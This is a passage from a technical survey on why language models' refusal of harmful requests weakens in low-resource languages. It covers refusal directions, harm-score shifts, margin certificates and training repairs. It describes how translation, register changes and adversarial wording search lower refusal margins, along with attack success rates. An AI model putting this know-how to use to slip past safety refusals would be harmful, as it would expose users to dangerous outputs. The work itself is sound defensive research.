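Most of these studies reduce each request to a single number. At every layer, a model has a vector of several thousand numbers for the last word fragment of the request. Aziz and colleagues average these vectors over a set of harmful requests and, separately, over a set of harmless ones. The harmfulness direction v runs from the harmless average to the harmful average, scaled to a length of 1:

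v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖.

The harmfulness score of a new request with activation vector z is its projection onto v:

s = z · v.

The score measures only how far z lies along this direction. Suppose the vectors had two entries, with harmless requests averaging (0, 0) and harmful ones (3, 4). Then v = (0.6, 0.8), the two averages score 0 and 5, and a request at (2, 1) scores 2, a little closer to the harmless average.

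*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) showed that a single direction in a model's activations has a causal role in refusal in English, because changing activations along it changed how often models refused.

The direction reflects every difference between the two sets of prompts, including ones unrelated to harm. If the harmful prompts are mostly commands and the harmless ones mostly questions, the score will partly measure that grammatical difference. A single direction also cannot describe all refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 sets of refusals and found them distinct. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear requests or of tasks beyond the model's abilities.

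### Shifted scores and overlapping scores

Two changes in the scores can reduce refusals. Suppose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In English, harmless requests average 0, harmful ones average 3, and the model refuses anything above 1.5. In one target language, all scores are 2 points lower. In another, only the harmful requests score lower, so the two curves overlap more.

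| | English | Shifted language | Overlapping language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of harmless requests | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Average score of harmful requests | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Missed refusals at the English threshold | 7% | 69% | 69% |
| Over-refusals at the English threshold | 7% | 0.02% | 7% |
| Best threshold for the language | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Errors of each kind at the best threshold | 7% | 7% | 31% |

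The model fails to refuse 69% of harmful requests in both target languages. In the shifted language, lowering the threshold to −0.5 makes refusal as accurate as in English. In the overlapping language, even at the best threshold, the model misclassifies 31% of harmful requests and 31% of harmless ones, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. The AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, distinguishes the two cases because overlap lowers it and a shift does not change it.

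In the theory, the difference appears in the ideal joint error, λ, and depends on whether the classifiers in H can use the language of the request. The next table compares a class of classifiers that apply one threshold to every language with a class that can set a separate threshold for each. It assumes that half the requests are harmful.

| | Shifted language | Overlapping language |
|---|---|---|
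| λ, one threshold for both languages | 31% | 42% |
| λ, separate thresholds | 13% | 38% |
| ½d, one threshold | 35% | 34% |
| ½d, separate thresholds | 100% | 100% |
| Upper bound on target error, one threshold | 74% | 83% |
| Actual target error at the English threshold | 35% | 38% |

Separate thresholds cut λ by more than half in the shifted language but barely reduce it in the overlapping one. They also make the bound vacuous, because the larger hypothesis class contains a classifier that refuses everything in one language and nothing in the other. With a single threshold, the bound is informative but loose, and it is similar for the two languages, so a developer could not use it to determine which kind of failure to repair.

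A shift also changes how likely a request with a given score is to be harmful. If half the requests are harmful, a request that scores 0 has a 1% chance of being harmful in English and an 82% chance in the shifted language. Parallel prompts remove most conditional shift between requests and labels, but conditional shift can reappear between scores and labels.

### Parallel directions and weaker clusters

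In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues compared refusal directions across 14 languages. The directions were nearly parallel, and in causal tests a direction computed in one language also controlled refusal in the others. Yoruba was a partial exception because strengthening the refusal signal in Yoruba restored refusal less completely.

Two languages can have parallel directions and still differ in how far apart their harmful and harmless requests lie. The team measured this separation with the silhouette score. For each request, a is the average distance to others of its own kind, and b is the average distance to requests of the other kind. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all requests. It approaches 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart, and 0 when they overlap.

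| | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Silhouette, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Silhouette, Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Harmful requests answered, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 82.9% |

Harmful and harmless requests were best separated in English in all three models. The harmful requests that the models answered lay between the harmless cluster and the refused requests. Xinpeng Wang and colleagues conclude that poor separation is a key reason refusal fails outside English. That would make this the overlapping case.

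The silhouette score is weak evidence for that. In Llama it is higher for Yoruba than for German, although the model answered 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The paper attributes this to Yoruba's harmful requests forming a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones.

The silhouette score also counts distances in every dimension, most of which may have nothing to do with harm. The English curves in the example above are 3 points apart. If we add 100 dimensions of random variation, the typical distance between two requests is about 14.2 within a group and 14.5 between groups, so the silhouette score is only about 0.02. The harmfulness score still has an AUC of 0.98, so a threshold on it can work even when the silhouette score is low.

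### Scores that fall but keep their order

Aziz and colleagues tested the same three models on an extended version of the same prompts and measured separation along the harmfulness direction alone. They computed the direction from ten high-resource languages together, then scored requests in all 23. The models still refused 78.9% of harmful requests in the middle group of languages, but only 43.9% in the low-resource group. The AUC for this separation nevertheless stayed above 0.85 in most languages, including some where the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests.

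In all three models, harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages, as in the shifted case. The team concluded that the models usually represent the harm but fail to act on it.

If the scores have only shifted, a few labelled examples should be enough to find the new threshold. One or two harmful and harmless examples per language often improved classification. With so few examples, keeping the high-resource direction and moving the threshold usually worked better than computing a new direction. For Gemma, a classifier calibrated on one low-resource language had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.912 on that language and 0.908 on the others. For Llama, F1 dropped from 0.804 to 0.628, so a single correction would not work for all its low-resource languages.

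The team also used a classifier calibrated on 32 examples of each kind to decide when to strengthen or remove the harm signal during generation. This raised refusal of harmful requests in low-resource languages from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless requests rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. When the method had no target-language examples, it helped Qwen and Gemma but made Llama less selective.

These results show that a useful signal remains, but not that it is as good as the signal in English. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow normal distributions with equal variance, an AUC of 0.85 means that the best threshold still misses 23% of harmful requests and refuses 23% of harmless ones.

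The models' own refusals give another way to tell a shift from an overlap. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, borrows a method from signal detection theory. Let R be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. With z as the inverse of the normal distribution function,

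d′ = z(R) − z(F),

c = −½ [z(R) + z(F)].

Here d′ is the distance between the two curves, and c is how far the threshold lies above their midpoint. A pure downward shift in scores would raise c and leave d′ unchanged. The table applies these formulas to the average refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues report.

| Model and languages | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
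|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, high-resource | 85.6% | 0.9% | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Qwen, low-resource | 28.8% | 13.5% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Llama, high-resource | 83.5% | 0.6% | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Llama, low-resource | 32.5% | 5.9% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemma, high-resource | 94.5% | 1.7% | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemma, low-resource | 70.3% | 10.1% | 1.8 | 0.4 |

In all three models, d′ falls sharply and c rises only a little, which looks much more like the overlapping case. The models refused fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages but more harmless ones, whereas a pure shift would have reduced both. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals barely depended on whether a request was harmful.

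The comparison is rough because averaging over languages with different thresholds can lower d′, and the model may have refused some harmless prompts because it did not understand them. Still, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, while Qwen's refusals have a d′ of 0.5. Qwen's activations seem to contain information about harm that is not reflected in its refusals, and moving the model's own threshold would not recover that information.

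### Harmless requests that look harmful

A high AUC can also result from an easy test. Aziz and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, and these differ from the harmful prompts in topic and wording as well as in harm. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a linear classifier on English activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then tested it in nine other languages. They ran an easy version, with harmful and harmless prompts from unrelated collections, and a hard version using XSTest, in which harmless questions are worded like harmful ones.

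| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, easy | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

On the easy prompts, the AUC was high everywhere. On the hard ones, Qwen's AUC fell to 0.79 in Swahili and 0.56 in Amharic. Under the bell-curve assumption, even the best threshold would misclassify about 29% of Swahili requests and 46% of Amharic ones. Balani and Panda argue that resetting a threshold can recover refusals from a weak signal, so successful calibration does not show that the representation is intact.

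Translation quality does not seem to explain the whole loss. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts had nearly equal scores when the researchers translated them back into English, but Qwen's AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by only 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. But the back-translation scores measure overall similarity to the original, and a translation can score well while losing the one word that made a question harmless.

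The choice of layer could also explain part of the fall. For each version, the researchers used the layer where the classifier did best in English. With easy prompts, this was layer 13 of 28 for Qwen and layer 3 of 32 for Aya. With hard prompts, it was layer 23 for Qwen and layer 20 for Aya, and English and other languages may be less alike in these later layers. Results for both kinds of prompt at the same layer would show whether the choice of layer contributed to the fall.

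Ifebi and colleagues also used closely matched prompts, replacing the harmful phrases in each request with benign ones of similar structure and length. They then trained a separate classifier in each of 18 languages, which tests whether information about harm is present at all, wherever it lies. The AUC was at least 0.85 in the first three of their four resource tiers. In Yoruba and Zulu, it was close to chance in the later layers of all three models, so no threshold on these classifiers' scores would restore refusal there.

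Swahili is in the third tier. Qwen answered nearly every harmful Swahili prompt in that study, although a classifier trained on Swahili could still detect the harm. This is compatible with Balani and Panda's weaker Swahili result, because their classifier was trained only on English and would miss information about harm if Swahili encodes it along a different direction.

### How much of the English direction survives

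Oppong and colleagues asked how much of the English direction appears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Let r_en be the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations in English, before scaling, and r_L the same difference in language L. The retained component is

(r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%.

The retained component equals the cosine of the angle between the two differences, multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. If the two differences pointed in the same direction but the Swahili one was half as long, the retained component would be 50%.

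For literal translations at layer 16, it was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Localised prompts gave similar results. The paper concludes that the models have no universal representation of harm covering these languages.

The comparison took its harmless English prompts from a safety dataset, but its harmless prompts in the African languages came from unrelated collections, including a Twi–English translation corpus, and were not translations of the English ones. The measured difference therefore reflects topic and format as well as harm.

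Suppose the true effect of harm is (1, 0) in both English and Twi, so the harm signal survives fully in Twi. If the harmful Twi prompts also differ from the harmless Twi texts by (−0.9, 3) for reasons unrelated to harm, the measured difference is (0.1, 3) and the retained component is 10%. The low figures could therefore reflect either a real loss of the harm signal or a mismatch between datasets.

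The mismatch also affects the comparison between literal and localised prompts. Within each language, the differences computed from the two sets of prompts had cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. Both differences are measured from the same harmless average, so a large gap between the datasets would make them similar regardless of how the model processed the harmful content.

### Transfer that works in one direction

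In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova added three low-resource languages, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, to the 14 that Xinpeng Wang and colleagues studied, and tested them on Qwen2.5-14B. The model answered 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

Ivanova tested transfer causally by altering activations along a given direction and measuring the share of the remaining refusals that changed. This share was 0.81 for the English direction on Bashkir requests, but only 0.01 for the Bashkir direction on English requests. A measure based only on the angle between the two directions could not have predicted this difference, because the angle is the same whichever language comes first. Standard divergences such as d_HΔH could not have predicted it either, because they are also the same whichever language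 is the source.

The paper concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably affect refusal in any language. Its figures support this less clearly for Tajik, whose direction had an effect, by the same formula, of 0.30 on English requests and 0.63 on Belarusian ones. The effects on Bashkir and Tajik requests are also hard to measure, because the model refused so few of them to begin with. For Tajik requests, a change of one percentage point in the refusal rate changes the effect by about 0.13.

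The Bashkir direction may be a poor estimate. The procedure first discards harmful requests that the model shows little sign of refusing, and in Bashkir that could be most of them. A direction estimated from few or unusual requests would have little effect in any language, while the well-estimated English direction could still work in Bashkir.

Ivanova extracted the directions at layer 30, where those for Bashkir and English were almost at right angles. The Bashkir and English directions were most similar at layers 35–40, and the Tajik and English directions at layers 20–25, so a comparison at one fixed layer can miss a signal at other layers. The silhouette scores fell from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir, roughly in line with refusal.

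### Between detecting harm and refusing

Refusal can also fail after the model has detected harm. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages, using harmful prompts paired with similar harmless ones. At layer 11 of 19, the harmfulness directions for English and five Indian languages were nearly the same, with cosines of about 0.90, but the signal was weaker in the Indian languages. The distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts was 22 to 25 in those languages, compared with 37.4 in English.

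Kompella and Mahajan also computed a direction from requests the model answered to requests it refused. This direction was nearly at right angles to the harmfulness direction in every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10 overall, and the difference between answered and refused requests along it was largest in the last layers. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word fragment through a few of many specialised subnetworks. In the middle of the network, the model used many of the same subnetworks for harmful requests in English and in the Indian languages, but by the last layer it used almost none in common. They conclude that detection carries over between languages and that the gap arises later, when the model produces the refusal.

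The choice of layer matters for any bound computed on activations. A classifier identified the language of a request with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18; guessing would give 17%. The divergence between languages should therefore be smallest in the middle of the network. But a bound computed at layer 11 would limit the errors of a classifier reading that layer, not those of the model itself. The model's refusals also depend on later layers, where the languages are again easy to tell apart.

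The failures that remained after Aziz and colleagues' intervention fit this account for some models. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled 93.7% of the harmful requests that still got an answer as harmless, so a better threshold might have caught many of them. In Qwen, the classifier had labelled 67.8% of such requests as harmful, and the model answered them even with a stronger harm signal. In Llama, the split was about even. For many of the Qwen and Llama failures, neither a new threshold nor better separation at that layer would have been enough.

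### How far the results can be reconciled

Three of the studies tested Swahili and Amharic on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, so their results can be compared directly.

| Measure | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, Aziz and colleagues | 22.9% | 4.4% |
| Retained component, literal translations, Oppong and colleagues | −1.1% | −1.2% |
| AUC with easy prompts, Balani and Panda | 0.99 | 0.98 |
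| AUC with hard prompts, Balani and Panda | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The model barely refuses in Amharic, and its internal harm signal there is nearly perfect, close to useless or absent, depending on the measure. Much of this variation comes from the choice of harmless prompts. Harmless prompts that are unrelated to the harmful ones are easy to tell apart from them if they come from the same source in every language, as in Balani and Panda's easy test. If their source differs between languages, they can hide a direction that the languages share, which may have affected the results of Oppong and colleagues.

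The measured angle between two languages' directions also depends on how the directions are estimated. Ifebi and colleagues found angles of 40–65° between the harm signals of English and other high-resource languages, rising to nearly 90° in the lowest tier. By comparison, the cosine of 0.90 in Sarvam-30B corresponds to an angle of only 26°. Ifebi and colleagues took their directions from classifiers trained on fewer examples than dimensions, so many directions separate the training prompts equally well, and the chosen ones can differ between languages by chance. Most of the other studies used differences of averages, which are less sensitive to this.

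Studies also disagree because they judge replies differently. Xinpeng Wang and colleagues report that Gemma complied with 56.6% of harmful requests in Yoruba, while Aziz and colleagues' figures imply that it failed to refuse 33.4%. Wang's team translated the replies into English and used WildGuard, a content moderation model, while Aziz's team had GPT-4o-mini judge the original replies. For Llama in Japanese, Wang's team found the lower rate, 25.0% compared with 43.0%.

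Shifted scores are therefore the better-supported explanation for languages that a model handles fairly well. In the least-resourced languages, such as Amharic and Yoruba, matched prompts provide evidence of lost separation as well. Lost separation would also explain why calibration recovered only part of the missing refusals.

The studies disagree about where in the network harm becomes detectable. Ifebi and colleagues' classifiers detected it from early layers onward, and in Sarvam-30B the signal appeared mid-network. But *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), which examined three models in eight languages, found almost no safety signal in early layers and none in the middle layers of Qwen and Gemma. The studies also disagree about Yoruba. Its direction was roughly parallel to the English one in the smaller models Xinpeng Wang and colleagues studied, but diverged from it in Ivanova's larger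 Qwen model. Because Ivanova used both a different model and a different layer, the cause of this difference is unknown.

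## Guarantees based on the refusal margin

The bounds of Ben-David and colleagues compare all requests in one language with all requests in another. A narrower approach limits how much translation can change a single request's refusal margin, the amount by which its score exceeds the refusal threshold. If every translation lowers the score by less than the English margin, the model will refuse them all. *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) works out when this guarantee holds and what a developer can do when it fails.

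### How far a translation moves the margin

Ahnouch and Elaachak use the term "semantic fiber" for a request together with its translations and paraphrases. People have to decide which versions belong to the same fiber before they examine the model, so that the model's behaviour cannot influence what counts as the same request.

Let h(x) be the model's activations at one layer for request x, u a list of weights and τ a threshold. The refusal margin is

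M(x) = u · h(x) − τ,

and the model refuses when M(x) is above zero. The weights could come from the harmfulness direction or from a separate safety classifier that takes the activations as input. For two versions x and x′ of the same request, the threshold cancels, and the change in margin is

M(x′) − M(x) = u · (h(x′) − h(x)).

This change, called the drift, is zero for every pair of versions exactly when u is orthogonal to the difference between each pair's activations.

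In the invented example below, activations have only two entries, u = (1, 0.5) and τ = 2.

| Version | Activations | Margin | Drift from English | Distance from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (3, 1) | 1.5 | – | – |
| Swahili | (2, 3) | 1.5 | 0 | 2.24 |
| Amharic | (1, 1.5) | −0.25 | −1.75 | 2.06 |

The Swahili version is further from the English version than the Amharic version is, but the Swahili margin is unchanged. The model answers the Amharic version because that version's activations moved in a direction that affects the score. Zero drift is therefore a much weaker requirement than language-invariant representation. Refusal would still carry over to Swahili even if a classifier could identify the language perfectly from these activations.

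A model can also refuse after some drift, since a margin that falls from 1.5 to 0.2 is still positive. A cross-lingual refusal failure occurs only when the margin is positive in English and zero or negative in the other language.

### The worst-case certificate

Suppose we know the set A of all differences in activations that translating a request can produce. The largest possible fall in the margin is

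D = max (−u · d), over all differences d in A,

and the lowest margin that any translation can have is M(x) − D. If D is smaller than M(x), the model refuses every translation whose difference from the English version is in A.

If we know only that the differences are no longer than r, then D is at most r times the length of u. In the example, u has length 1.12, so the English margin of 1.5 guarantees refusal for any difference shorter than 1.34. Both translations are further than that from the English version, so neither refusal is guaranteed, although the model does refuse the Swahili one. A more precise description of A could extend the guarantee to larger differences. If translation could move the activations only along the line from the English version to the Swahili one, D would be zero and the guarantee would hold at any distance.

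Certificates for other neural networks work the same way. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that dividing a classifier's margin by the largest factor by which it can amplify a change in its input gives a radius within which its decision cannot change. For a linear score, that factor is the length of u.

Ahnouch and Elaachak mostly describe activations as sums of features. A developer can estimate these features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many simpler components. They write h(x) = Wz(x) + ε(x), where z(x) records how active each feature is, the columns of W are the features' directions, and ε(x) is the part the features don't explain. If ε(x) is never longer than η, the guarantee requires a margin above D + 2η‖u‖, where D now comes from the features alone. In the example, η = 0.1 would raise the required margin by 0.22.

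### The probability of a missed refusal

A worst-case limit does not show how often refusal fails. In one synthetic test, Ahnouch and Elaachak compared two arrangements of language features. For activation differences of equal length, the worst possible drift was only 13% larger in one arrangement than in the other. But large drifts were much more common in that arrangement, so its rate of missed refusals was 30.7%, compared with 1.5% in the other.

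To estimate the frequency, they treat the drift as random. Let m be the midpoint between the margins in the two languages, and let the drift follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The English margin is m minus half the drift, and the target margin is m plus half the drift. For positive m, the model refuses in English and answers in the target language when the drift is −2m or lower, which has probability

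**Φ(−2m/σ),**

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With m = 1, about 2.3% of refusals fail at σ = 1 and 15.9% at σ = 2.

The midpoint is easy to confuse with the English margin, but it also depends on the target score, so English data alone isn't enough to calculate it. If every English margin is 1 and the drift is independent of it, a refusal fails when the drift is −1 or lower. This happens with probability Φ(−1/σ), which is 15.9% at σ = 1 and 30.9% at σ = 2.

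The assumption that drift averages zero is also doubtful, because Aziz and colleagues found lower scores in low-resource languages. With m = 1 and σ = 1, lowering the average drift from 0 to −1 raises the failure probability from 2.3% to 15.9%.

In the synthetic test, the formula predicted a failure rate of 1.4% for the safer arrangement and 25.9% for the other. The observed rates were 1.5% and 30.7%. Ahnouch and Elaachak attribute the shortfall to heavy tails in the drift, and treat the formula as a minimum. Heavy tails do not explain it, because failure in the second arrangement begins only 0.65 standard deviations below zero. A heavy-tailed mixture of bell curves has less probability beyond that point than a single bell curve with the same standard deviation. A more likely cause is that they rescaled all activation differences to the same length, which caps the drift and makes moderate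 drifts more common. The formula can therefore overestimate or underestimate the failure rate, depending on how the drift is distributed.

### Three diagnoses for the same failure

When the margin drifts too far, a developer could change the score or retrain the model. Ahnouch and Elaachak offer a way to choose. Let w be the direction of the harm signal and W_B the matrix whose columns are the directions of the language features. The current score's sensitivity to language is

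ρ = ‖W_Bᵀu‖,

the combined size of its responses to all the language features. The lowest sensitivity that any linear score could reach is

χ = min ‖W_Bᵀr‖, over all weights r with r · w = 1.

The condition r · w = 1 keeps the score's response to harm at full strength. Without it, the best score would be one that did not respond to anything.

A small example shows why ρ alone is not enough. Suppose activations have three entries, the harm signal is (1, 0, 0), and the current score uses only the first entry. If the language features are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8), the score's response to each is 0.6, so ρ = 0.85. Changing the score's weights to (1, −0.75, −0.75) keeps the response to harm at 1 and cancels both language features, so χ = 0.

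If the second language feature is instead (0.6, −0.8, 0), the current score still has ρ = 0.85. But for any weights (1, a, b), the responses to the two language features are 0.6 + 0.8a and 0.6 − 0.8a, which add up to 1.2, so they cannot both be zero. The best choice is a = 0, which leaves χ = 0.85. Because the harm signal is now a weighted sum of the language features, no linear score can separate it from them.

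Even when χ is zero, the exact fix may be unusable because long weight vectors amplify any error in the activations. If the harm signal has length 1 and makes an angle θ with the space that the language features span, the shortest weight vector that gives an exact fix has length 1/sin θ. This length is 2 at 30° and about 57 at 1°.

| Diagnosis | ρ | χ | Length of the exact fix | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
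| Faulty readout | High | Low | Moderate | The score |
| Unstable exact fix | High | Low | Very large | The score, with a limit on its weights, or the representation |
| Harm signal entangled with language | High | High | No exact fix | The representation |

For an unstable fix, Ahnouch and Elaachak propose choosing r to minimise

‖W_Bᵀr‖² + λ‖r‖², with r · w = 1.

A small λ brings the score close to the exact fix, while a large one keeps its weights short and accepts more drift.

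Different diagnoses may fit different real models. *When Safety Speaks a Language* reports that safety features and language features pointed in similar directions in Llama and Qwen, most strongly in the late layers, but were largely separate in Gemma. Intervening on the safety features could also change the reply's language. The comparison used cosine similarity between the top five features of each kind, which does not establish that χ is high. In the first case above, for example, each language feature has a cosine of 0.6 with the harm signal, yet an exact fix exists.

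### Tests of the diagnoses

Ahnouch and Elaachak built three synthetic representations in which the original score was the same for each request. They estimated new scores on 4,000 sets of translations, chose settings on another 2,000 and tested on a further 2,000. These "translations" were artificial variations in a block of features and involved no text.

| | Faulty readout | Unstable exact fix | Entangled signal |
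|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| χ | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Length of the exact fix | 1.35 | 91.6 | No exact fix |
| Average drift, original score | 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.518 |
| Average drift, regularized score | 0.150 | 0.453 | 0.519 |
| Balanced accuracy, exact fix | 99.99% | 52.2% | No exact fix |

The regularized score cut drift by 71% for the faulty readout and 13% for the unstable fix, but did not reduce it for the entangled signal. In the unstable case, the exact fix classified requests little better than guessing. Increasing the number of audited sets from 16 to 2,048 reduced the drift remaining after repair only from 95% of the original to 87% there, and it stayed at 100% for the entangled signal.

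Across 66 other synthetic representations, the ratio χ/ρ had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the share of drift left after repair. These tests confirm that the diagnosis works when activations are sums of known features, but they provide no evidence about how common each problem is in language models.

The only test on a real model used a multilingual sentence encoder and 300 professionally translated sentences from FLORES-200, a public translation dataset. Ahnouch and Elaachak estimated the language differences from four languages and held back three others. The test did not measure refusal, because all the text was harmless and the score measured how closely each sentence matched a benign English query.

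The score direction lay almost entirely within the space of language differences (97.9% of its length), so the exact fix needed weights 4.9 times as long. On held-out sentences, the fix increased average drift by 47%, and the resulting score had a correlation of only 0.26 with the original English score. Ahnouch and Elaachak conclude that the fix had fitted noise in the estimated differences.

The regularized score had weights of length 1.07 and kept a correlation of 0.92 with the original English score. It reduced drift by 7% in the four audited languages (from 0.122 to 0.114) and by 13% in the other three (from 0.213 to 0.186). The other three still drifted more after the repair than the audited languages had before it, so an estimate based only on the audited languages would have understated their drift.

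Another repair comes with a guarantee for new languages. It removes from u everything that lies in the space spanned by the audited differences, leaving u′. The drift for a new difference d is then at most

‖u′‖ · ‖the part of d outside the audited space‖.

If Hausa changed activations only in ways already seen in Swahili and Amharic, its drift would be zero. But the removal may also take away much of the harm signal. In a synthetic test where Ahnouch and Elaachak supplied the true space of language differences, the removal cut missed refusals from 28.8% to 0.04% but also eliminated 97.8% of the squared length of u.

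### Closing the gap by training

If the harm signal is entangled with language, the developer has to change the representation. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (ICML 2026) does this using a related margin, which measures how well harmful prompts are separated from the region of activation space that harmless prompts occupy. The margin gap is how far this separation falls short of the separation in English. Harmful prompts were significantly less separated in low-resource languages, and the gap was "strongly correlated" with attack success rates.

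The training method, SMO, uses each example's gap as its signal, with the English representation as the reference for the other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced attack success in low-resource languages to near zero, and often to zero, while general multilingual performance stayed strong. *MPO* (2025), an earlier method, takes its signal from gaps in the model's internal reward. MPO also made safe and unsafe answers in Swahili easier to tell apart inside the model.

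SMO's results support the idea that poor separation contributes to missed refusals, though training can change many other things in a model. The low attack success rates could also come from over-refusal. General performance tests would detect a model that refuses everything, but might miss one that refuses harmless questions worded like harmful ones.

The gap is also different from drift, because it stays the same when all scores fall by the same amount. A developer who tracked only the gap would miss the lower scores that Aziz and colleagues found in the same two models.

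### What the guarantee assumes

The drift formula is exact for a linear score at one layer, so it suits a safety classifier that takes activations as input and blocks requests that score above a threshold. It suits a model's own refusals less well, because they also depend on later layers.

One direction may not be enough either. Ifebi and colleagues examined five refusal directions in each of three models, and only the main one carried over between languages. The other four had margins near or below zero. Ahnouch and Elaachak extend their diagnosis to several scores at once, but still assume that each score is linear.

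They also propose a test of linearity. An experimenter sets two features to chosen values, then repeats this in the opposite order. The linear model predicts how much the two results should differ, and any remaining difference shows that the model does not apply. In synthetic systems with added nonlinearity, this remaining difference predicted the error from combining three such changes with a rank correlation of 0.96. Nobody has yet reported running the test on a language model's refusals.

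The guarantee also assumes a particular set of translations. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) found a 17-point difference in attack success between two framings of the same harmful content in Bengali. Switching the same prompts from English to formal Bengali raised attack success by 13 points, a smaller effect than the framing had. A certificate based on one formal translation of each request would not cover casual wording. Including more wordings makes the guarantee more useful but enlarges A and can raise D until few requests qualify.

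The assumption about the size of A is the hardest to check. If A is a ball, it may include differences that no real text produces, which would make the limit too pessimistic. If A contains only the differences seen so far, the next translation may produce a difference outside it.

An attacker makes this worse by searching for the wording that lowers the score most. The probability formula then no longer applies, because the drift is not a random draw. The worst-case certificate still holds if A includes everything the attacker can write, but auditing translations cannot establish that it does. *Lipschitz Thinking* notes that harmful perturbations are easy to find by search but rarely occur by chance, so tests on known cases give no guarantee about other inputs.

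### What each kind of bound covers

A margin certificate applies to a single request and depends only on changes that affect the score in use. It has no term for the ideal joint error, doesn't depend on the base rate of harmful requests, and can hold even when the HΔH-divergence is at its maximum.

Margins can also limit the overall rate of missed refusals. For harmful requests with faithful translations and any number D, a refusal can be missing in Swahili only if the English margin was at most D or the margin fell by more than D. Therefore

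missed refusals in Swahili ≤ Pr[English margin ≤ D] + Pr[fall in margin > D].

In the earlier example of a shifted language, the English margins of harmful requests averaged 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and every score fell by 2. With D = 2, the limit is 69% + 0%, which equals the actual rate of missed refusals. For the same case, the divergence bound on total error was 74%, while the actual total error was 35%.

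However, a margin certificate can only preserve the English decision. If the model wrongly answers a harmful request in English, the certificate offers no protection in any language. It also doesn't apply to requests with no English counterpart in the audit, such as those about *jeonse* fraud. A bound on whole distributions covers such requests if the samples represent them, and it counts over-refusals as well as missed refusals. It also allows the correct label to change between languages, though this makes the ideal joint error larger, whereas the certificate assumes that every version of a request should be treated the same way.

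The certificate would be most useful if developers could measure drift on existing translations of harmless text and apply the result to harmful English prompts. But harmful and harmless requests may not drift equally. In Sarvam-30B they did not, since their average activations were closer together in Indian languages than in English. To check this for another language, developers would have to translate some harmful requests, and they could then use those translations to test refusal directly.

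## Experiments that try to carry refusal training into other languages

A developer who has translated harmful requests into a language can use them for training as well as testing. Most languages have no such data, so researchers have looked for training methods whose effects carry over from other languages. Their experiments also test the theory. If a method makes a model's internal representations of two languages more similar, the divergence term of the upper bound falls, and researchers can check whether missed refusals also become less common.

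Researchers have tried to align languages in three ways. Marginal alignment matches all requests in one language with all requests in another. Class alignment matches harmful requests with harmful ones and harmless requests with harmless ones. Semantic alignment matches each request with its translation, which also aligns the classes as long as translation preserves the harmful or harmless label.

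### Hiding the language from a classifier

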